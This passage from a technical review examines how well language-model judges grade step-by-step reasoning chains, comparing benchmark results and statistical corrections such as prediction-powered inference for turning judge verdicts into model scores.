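Repeated judging may also help with long chains. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) covers chains of tens to hundreds of steps, in which one bad step can spoil everything after it. A panel of judges built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored up to 12 points higher than single frontier models.

### Commonsense questions

The low scores on StrategyQA and Cosmos QA could mean either that GPT-4 judged badly or that the labels were unreliable. Molfese and colleagues built a set of 2,421 commonsense chains with more careful labels. Seven small models wrote the chains, for questions from four datasets, including StrategyQA. Three experts marked the first faulty step and could discard a question as ambiguous or badly labelled, and 358 were dropped. On 100 chains that all three experts read, their agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than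 two people. People can therefore agree well on commonsense reasoning, at least when they have clear instructions and can leave out bad questions.

Molfese and colleagues report that 24% of all their StrategyQA chains had a right answer but flawed reasoning. That is about 42% of the chains with a right answer, which supports the earlier finding by Hao and colleagues of 39% for Llama 2 70B. The two studies used different models and annotators, so the high rate probably comes from the yes/no questions themselves rather than from one model or one group's standards.

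Judges were much better at detecting a flawed chain than at locating the error. When o1-mini had the reference answer, it rejected 90% of the flawed chains, averaged over the four datasets, and correctly identified the faulty step in 68%. The next table compares o1-mini's verdicts on whole chains with answer-only grading.

| Dataset | Answer-only: accuracy | Answer-only: flawed chains rejected | o1-mini: accuracy | o1-mini: flawed chains rejected |
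|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| QASC | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| StrategyQA | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

On StrategyQA, o1-mini beats answer-only grading by 15 points, while AutoRace beat it by 3 in the tests by Hao and colleagues. Much of the difference may come from the reference answer, which AutoRace did not have. A judge with the reference answer can reject chains whose answers don't match it, then look for faults in the rest. On CommonsenseQA, however, o1-mini rejected enough sound chains to cancel the gain.

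Without the reference answer, o1-mini's average F1 for locating errors fell from 74 to 62, and GPT-4o's from 69 to 61. On StrategyQA, the reference answer raised the share of sound chains that o1-mini accepted from 77% to 85%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 90% to 73%.

Molfese and colleagues also tested five process reward models, which are usually small models trained to score each step of a solution. These five were trained on mathematics. Their average F1 was 21, compared with 55 for the general-purpose judges, because they accepted almost everything. On StrategyQA they passed 83% of the sound chains but located only 12% of the errors. *LSR-Ben* (2026) similarly reports that, on logic and science questions, process reward models tended to overlook errors and general-purpose models tended to report too many.

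### A test set made from disagreements

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) tested judges on questions that come with documents, where each step has to follow from the documents. The passages came from Wikipedia and from reasoning exams. Three language models judged about 160,000 chains step by step. People then labeled 437 chains, chosen because the three models disagreed most on them. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.82 on whether a step was supported.

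Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 of 81 for telling supported steps from unsupported ones. GPT-5.4 scored 79 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 46. (This F1 counts individual steps and is different from the one for ProcessBench.)

Selecting chains on which the three models disagreed lowers these scores, because the steps they agreed on, 79% of all those they judged, are mostly the easy ones. If a judge were right on 97% of the agreed steps and 70% of the disputed ones (both numbers are invented), its accuracy on an ordinary sample would be 0.79 × 0.97 + 0.21 × 0.70 = 0.91. On a test set where half the steps are disputed, it would be about 0.84.

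Selecting disputed steps most disadvantages the three models whose verdicts were used to select them. When three yes/no verdicts split two to one, either one or two of them are right, so the three judges' average accuracy on the disputed steps must lie between 33% and 67%, however good they are. Two of the three also appear in the results, Qwen3.5-27B with an F1 of 75 and Qwen3.5-35B with 76. Part of Gemini's lead over them may come from this disadvantage.

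Pham and colleagues also tested the prompt without its list of error types, a comparison missing from the AutoRace paper. The F1 of Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, fell from 78 to 69, and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 75 to 69. The shorter prompt also asked only for a verdict on each step, without an explanation, so removing the list may not account for the whole drop. Other changes to the prompt affected the judges differently. Asking about one step at a time lowered Gemma's score by 10 points and raised Qwen's by 1. A prompt that worked well for GPT-4 may therefore not be the best one for newer judges.

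### Noticing an error and finding it

People who label natural mistakes can miss some or disagree about where the first one is. Mittal and Arike (2026) avoided this in *C2-Faith* by inserting mistakes deliberately. They took 450 mathematics chains in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one middle step so that it no longer followed from the steps before it. One rewrite changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24".

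Each judge was tested in two ways. In one test, it received the chain up to the altered step and assessed whether that step followed. In the other, it received the whole chain and output the number of the faulty step, or indicated that there was none. Both tests were repeated with the unaltered chains to count false alarms.

| Judge | One step: errors caught | One step: false alarms | Whole chain: error reported | Whole chain: right step named | Whole chain: false alarms |
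|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

All three judges reported an error in about nine out of ten altered chains, but identified the right step in only 56% to 68%. False alarms make these detection rates much less impressive. GPT-4.1 reported an error in 89% of the altered chains but also in 55% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy on whole chains is only 0.67, compared with 0.77 for o4-mini.

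The false alarms probably explain part of the gap between detecting errors and locating them. If a judge marks a sound step early in the chain as wrong, it gets credit for detecting an error but not for locating it. All three judges did tend to name a step that was too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average.

Checking every step separately would not have solved the problem, because a false alarm on any one step rejects the whole chain. With a false-alarm rate of 11.4% per step, GPT-4.1 would reject about 79% of sound chains with 13 steps, the median length, if its errors were independent. It rejected 55% of sound chains when it read the whole chain.

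An inserted mistake may also be easier to catch than one the model made itself. The steps after an inserted mistake are unchanged, so they still use the original, correct result and contradict the altered step. When a model makes its own mistake, it usually carries the wrong result forward, and the later steps agree with it.

The altered steps that o4-mini missed in the first test contained fewer mathematical symbols, on average, than the ones it caught. This may be because a changed claim in a sentence can still sound reasonable, whereas a changed number can be checked against the previous line. The pattern fits the lower scores on commonsense chains, which are almost entirely prose.

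Judges are even worse at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle of each chain and asked for a completeness score from 0 to 4. Even with 70% gone, the three judges gave average scores of about 3. GPT-4.1, given the original chain and the deleted steps, gave an average of 2.2. Missing steps were the most common fault in the GSM8K and Cosmos QA chains labelled by people for Golovneva and colleagues, so this weakness could matter for both tasks.

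### How a convincing chain affects the judge

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether including a reasoning chain makes a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. The judge was given a question and an answer, either alone or with the reasoning that led to it, and responded in one word whether it was sure the answer was correct. Answers counted as wrong if they didn't match the reference, so the study didn't test agreement with human labels on the reasoning.

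The table covers short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. It gives the share of wrong answers that two judges accepted, calculated from the published rates.

| Author of the answers | Qwen3-8B as judge: answer alone | Qwen3-8B as judge: with reasoning | GPT-4o as judge: answer alone | GPT-4o as judge: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% | 88% | 29% | 37% |
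| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 91% | 32% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23% | 91% | 17% | 87% |

Qwen3-8B, the weak judge, accepted most wrong answers after reading the reasoning, whichever model wrote it. Reasoning from the small Qwen models hardly affected GPT-4o, but GPT-4o accepted 87% of DeepSeek's wrong answers after reading DeepSeek's reasoning, compared with 17% when it saw only the answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar reversal. It found errors in Qwen3-8B's reasoning, which helped it accept fewer wrong answers (8%, down from 29%), but it also rejected more right answers (44%, up from 9%). With DeepSeek's reasoning, it accepted 63% of the wrong answers, up from 12%.

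One of the wrong answers was to the question of when Toyota first came to the United States. The reference answer is 1957. Qwen3-8B's chain stated that the first Toyota car sold there was from 1958, mentioned 1957 as a possible date for the first import, and ended with 1958. If the judge model can't produce the correct date itself, this chain gives it little evidence beyond what appears to be deliberation.

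A further experiment suggests that judges react strongly to how smoothly a chain reads. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, for instance that water freezes at 0 °C. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 49% to 18% when the statements came at the beginning, and to 39% when they came at the end. Whether the statements were true mattered less than the interruption. With the statements at the beginning, GPT-4o accepted 13% of answers when one of the four was false and 23% when all four were.

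These judges had to answer in one word, and a judge that could reason first might resist better. They were also judging facts they could not work out for themselves, whereas in mathematics a judge can redo the calculation. The effect is hard to measure on GSM8K because Qwen3-8B got only about 30 of the 500 questions wrong. When it judged its own answers, reading the reasoning raised its agreement with the reference answers from 75% to 95%. That rise doesn't show better judgment, because it accepted 99% of the answers and 94% of all its answers were right.

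The results are still a reason for caution about GPT-4's scores from 2024. Some of the faults in Llama 2's chains are blatant, like the argument about *A Tale of Two Cities* and the Bible. AutoRace rejected 88% of the flawed chains on average, while the eight judges that Yeadon and colleagues tested on physics solutions from recent frontier models rejected only 62% of the flawed ones. The skill of the model that wrote the chain may not be the only reason for the gap, because the subjects and labelling rules also differ, but the gap is consistent with the experiment with DeepSeek's reasoning.

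A model's accuracy as a judge may depend on whether it wrote the reasoning itself. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, includes a system that chooses between proofs by two different models. It relies on the observation that a model judges its own proofs poorly but another model's competently. The second model therefore critiques the first model's proof eight times, and the system keeps that proof only if the second model finds it correct in more than half of the critiques. Tu and colleagues found no such difference on factual questions. Qwen3-8B approved 61% of its answers when it judged them immediately after writing them and 62% when it judged them as an outside judge would. The larger Qwen3-14B approved 63% of the same answers. A model that wrote a faulty proof may well accept the same argument again when judging the proof, whereas on a factual question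 both models may lack the same fact.

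## What a judge's errors do to the scores of models

Researchers usually want to compare models rather than get a verdict on a single chain, so they have each model answer the same questions and report the share of its chains that the judge accepts. If the judge wrongly rejects more chains than it wrongly accepts, this score will be too low, and judging more chains won't correct it.

Hao and colleagues used AutoRace to score the reasoning chains of nine models. On StrategyQA, the models answered between 63% and 79% of the questions correctly, but the share of chains AutoRace accepted ranged from 28% to 91%, and the two measures ranked the models very differently. Llama 2 70B answered 76% of the questions correctly, but AutoRace accepted only 34% of its chains. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had the two highest shares of accepted chains and the two lowest shares of correct answers.

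Hao and colleagues think GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini considered the often ambiguous questions more thoroughly, while the other models relied on baseless assumptions. They suggest training on human preferences may explain the difference. They may be right, but some of the spread in scores could also come from the judge's errors.

### From the share of sound chains to the judge's score

Let p be the share of a model's chains that people would label correct. The judge accepts most of these chains and, by mistake, some of the others, so on average

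judge's score = p × (recall on correct chains) + (1 − p) × (1 − recall on incorrect chains).

On StrategyQA, AutoRace's recall is 0.72 for sound chains and 0.82 for unsound ones, so a model whose share of sound chains is p would score 0.72p + 0.18(1 − p), or 0.18 + 0.54p. Scores would range from 0.18 for a model with no sound chains to 0.72 for one with only sound chains. The score is too high for models with p below 0.39 and too low for models with p above that. The gap between any two models shrinks to 54% of its true size.

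Solving for p gives a corrected score:

p = (judge's score + recall on incorrect chains − 1) / (recall on correct chains + recall on incorrect chains − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For Llama 2 70B, the correction gives (0.34 − 0.18) / 0.54 = 0.30.

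The recalls are themselves estimates, which adds to the uncertainty. Suppose that the judge's score s comes from n chains, and that the recalls r₁ and r₀ come from m₁ sound and m₀ flawed chains. With J = r₁ + r₀ − 1, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² r₀(1 − r₀)/m₀ + p² r₁(1 − r₁)/m₁] / J².

With 71 sound and 129 flawed chains, the 95% margin of error on the estimate of 0.30 is about ±0.10, even if n is very large. Dividing by J² makes the correction unstable when the judge is poor.

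The human labels offer a check on the corrected score. People accepted 61% of Llama 2 70B's chains with a right answer and 10% of those with a wrong one. Since 76% of the model's answers were right, the share of sound chains should be 0.76 × 0.61 + 0.24 × 0.10 = 0.49. The correction lowered the score from 0.34 to 0.30, which is further from this estimate.

AutoRace accepted 34% of the chains, but it should have accepted about 44% if 49% of them were sound. Either it was stricter in the model comparison than in its own test, or fewer than 49% of the chains were sound. The mix of flawed chains should have raised the acceptance rate, because false-positive chains, which AutoRace detects less often, made up about 58% of the flawed chains in the model's ordinary output but 30% in the labelled set.

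### Corrected scores above 1

Applying the same correction to all nine models gives two impossible results.

| Model | Right final answer | AutoRace's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.65 | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
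| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

A judge with AutoRace's recalls should accept at most 72% of any model's chains on average. That figure comes from only 71 chains, so the true limit could be as high as 82%. Claude's score of 78% would fit under that limit, but GPT-4 Turbo's 91% would not. The error rates that Hao and colleagues measured on Llama 2's chains therefore cannot apply to GPT-4 Turbo's.

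One possible reason is that GPT-4 Turbo writes clearer chains. If it states every fact it relies on, the judge finds fewer gaps and accepts more of the sound chains. Most of the 0.91 would then come from chains that are sound.

The judge was itself GPT-4, probably the same Turbo version as one of the models it scored, so it may also favour a style like its own. However, Claude, which is unrelated to the judge, scored far above the other models. On GSM8K, AutoRace accepted 90% of Claude's chains and 86% of GPT-4 Turbo's, so it has no general preference for GPT-4's writing.

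Shared knowledge is a third candidate. If GPT-4 is wrong about a historical date, it may write the wrong date in a reasoning chain and then accept it when judging that chain. The GSM8K scores provide little evidence of this, because those problems require few outside facts.

GPT-4 Turbo answered 65% of the questions correctly, but the judge accepted 91% of its chains, so it must have accepted at least 26% despite a wrong answer. That is about three quarters of GPT-4 Turbo's chains with wrong answers, whereas people accepted only a tenth of Llama 2's chains with wrong answers. Perhaps GPT-4 Turbo mostly missed questions with a bad reference answer, or perhaps the judge accepted many flawed chains. Human labels for these chains would show which, but Hao and colleagues don't report any.

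*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much a judge's error rates depend on the model that wrote the reasoning. The judge, Mistral Large, read answers to multiple-choice biology questions with the chosen letter removed. Among responses with a right answer, it accepted 99% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler scored the judge against the answer key, so correctly rejecting bad reasoning counted as an error when the answer was right. Some of the gap may therefore reflect worse reasoning by Gemma.

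### Requiring a right answer and the judge's approval

A researcher with reference answers can combine the two ways of grading by accepting a chain only if its answer is right and the judge accepts it. Hao and colleagues suggest using AutoRace alongside the answer check but do not report the accuracy of the combination. It can be estimated for their 200 StrategyQA chains. Among the 100 with a right answer, AutoRace would accept about 44 of the sound chains and reject about 27 of the flawed ones. The answer check rejects all 100 chains with a wrong answer, and people also judged 90 of those flawed.

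The combined grader is right on about 161 chains, an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the answer check alone. This estimate assumes that AutoRace's recall is the same for sound chains with right and wrong answers. It also uses the 70.4% detection rate for false-positive chains, an average over tasks, because Hao and colleagues give no separate figure for StrategyQA. If the rate on StrategyQA were below about 44%, the combined grader would be less accurate than the answer check.

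Compared with the answer check, the judge raises recall on incorrect chains from 0.70 to 0.91 but lowers recall on correct chains from 0.86 to 0.62. Balanced accuracy falls slightly, from 0.78 to about 0.77.

On GSM8K, the combination would probably lower plain accuracy too. Only about 10 of the 110 chains with a right answer are flawed. The judge would catch about seven of those but wrongly reject about ten of the 100 sound ones.

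Combined grading would also bring the model scores closer together, because a combined score cannot exceed either of the separate scores. GPT-4 Turbo would drop from 0.91 to between 0.56 and 0.65, and Llama 2 70B would get at most 0.34. If GPT-4 Turbo lost many of its answer points because of bad reference answers, those reference answers would lower its combined score too.

### Correcting a score with a sample of human labels

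Researchers can have people label a small random sample of the chains they want to score, instead of relying on error rates from another model's chains. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses the sample to measure how far the judge's average is off.

Suppose a judge accepts 34% of 2,000 unlabelled chains. People then label another 100 chains drawn at random from the same model's output. Of these, people accept 45 and the judge accepts 36. The judge's score is 9 points too low on this sample, so the corrected score is 34% + 9% = 43%.

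A later version of the method adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the judge:

corrected score = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the unlabelled chains − judge's score on the sample).

This gives the same 0.43 when λ = 1 and the human score of 0.45 when λ = 0, where the judge's labels have no effect. Statisticians choose λ to minimize the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and does little harm to the estimate.

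Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the correction based on recalls. With the best λ, prediction-powered inference is as precise for yes/no verdicts as any method can be without further assumptions.

These results require a labelled sample from the same population as the chains being scored. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the share of sound chains differs between the labelled sample and the chains being scored. The correction based on recalls remains unbiased in that case, provided that the judge's recalls are the same in both sets. This matters for a set like BIG-Bench Mistake, where the researchers deliberately chose 85% of the chains because their answers were wrong.

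Fiedler's biology test shows how far off the estimates can be when the recalls differ between models. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table gives the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's score minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | – |
| Judge's raw scores | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Correction with Qwen's recalls for both models | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
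| Correction with each model's own recalls | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| Prediction-powered inference with tuned λ | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Using Qwen's recalls for both models made the error much worse, because it divided a gap that already had the wrong sign by a small J. Using separate recalls for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference got the sign right, but it overestimated the gap and its interval missed the true value. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equal, its estimate was −0.009 and its interval included the true difference of +0.003, while the raw scores put Gemma 4.6 points behind.

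A judge that agrees with people most of the time can still rank models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers yes/no questions where the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. If every model in a group is right whenever the judge is, the judge ranks them in exactly the reverse order, because a model gains a point for each mistake it shares with the judge and loses one for each it avoids.

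If a judge agrees with the true labels on a share r of the chains, the average score it gives a model can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Two models are therefore certain to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). With AutoRace's accuracy of 0.79 on StrategyQA, that threshold is 0.42. This is a worst case, and real judges usually err in similar directions for different models.

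### How many labels it takes

How much a judge helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. If people label n of N chains, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge as

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

The published recalls and label counts give AutoRace a ρ² of about 0.66 on GSM8K, 0.29 on StrategyQA and 0.07 on Cosmos QA. If humans had labelled 100 of 2,000 StrategyQA chains, adding AutoRace's verdicts would help about as much as 38 more human labels. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2.

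The next table applies these formulas to AutoRace. It gives the approximate number of human labels needed to estimate a model's score to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, if 30% of the model's chains are sound. The numbers apply when people label a random sample and the judge grades a very large number of chains.

| Task | Human labels only | Correction with recalls | Prediction-powered inference with tuned λ |
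|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 320 | 200 | 120 |
| StrategyQA | 320 | 860 | 230 |
| Cosmos QA | 320 | 3,100 | 290 |

On GSM8K, AutoRace would save a lot of human work with either method. On StrategyQA, correcting its score with newly measured recalls would take more than twice as many labels as ignoring the judge and averaging the labels. The correction is worthwhile there only if the same labels can be reused for many models, an assumption that failed for GPT-4 Turbo.

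Lee and colleagues find that the same limit applies in general. If the two recalls are equal, both must be above about 0.85 before the correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot replies was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

Even with prediction-powered inference, a judge can save almost no human labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a squared correlation (ρ²) of at most 0.085 between judges' scores and workers' ratings of AI responses. At that level, even the best weight on the judge's scores can narrow the margin of error by only about 4%.

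Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Llama 2's chains were therefore an easier case for GPT-4 than those of a new model better than GPT-4 would be.

Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each model in a comparison, and correcting for the judge's errors even when agreement looks high. In one simulation, tests using a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 falsely found a difference between two equal groups about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. AutoRace's kappa on GSM8K is also about 0.81, but the 37% is not an estimate for AutoRace because the simulated judge was strongly biased towards one group. The simulation does show that kappa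 alone cannot rule out such a bias.

### What a report of judge accuracy has to contain

Accuracy alone is not enough to correct a score, because many different pairs of recalls give the same accuracy. Fiedler and Arawjo both provide checklists for reporting. For judges of reasoning chains, a usable report needs at least the following:

- **Both recalls, with the number of sound and flawed chains behind each.** Readers can then calculate the correction, its margin of error and ρ².
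- **Separate results for each model that wrote the chains.** Fiedler also asks for the difference in J between models, with a confidence interval, before anyone uses the same recalls for both.
- **Separate results for right and wrong final answers.** Without these, the accuracy of combined grading on StrategyQA depends on a detection rate averaged over other tasks.
- **How the researchers chose the chains for labelling.** A random sample allows prediction-powered inference. If they chose chains by their final answers, they need to give the original proportions so that others can reweight the results.
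- **Who labelled the chains, under what rules, and how often they agreed.** A correction can only recover the score that these labellers would have given.
- **The judge's exact version, prompt, criteria list and cut-off.** A change to any of these can change the recalls. The researchers should also settle them on different chains from those used to measure the recalls, or the judge will look better than it is.
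- **The number of chains behind each model's score.** Hao and colleagues do not give this for their StrategyQA comparison, so nobody can calculate the full margin of error for the 0.34 or the 0.91.
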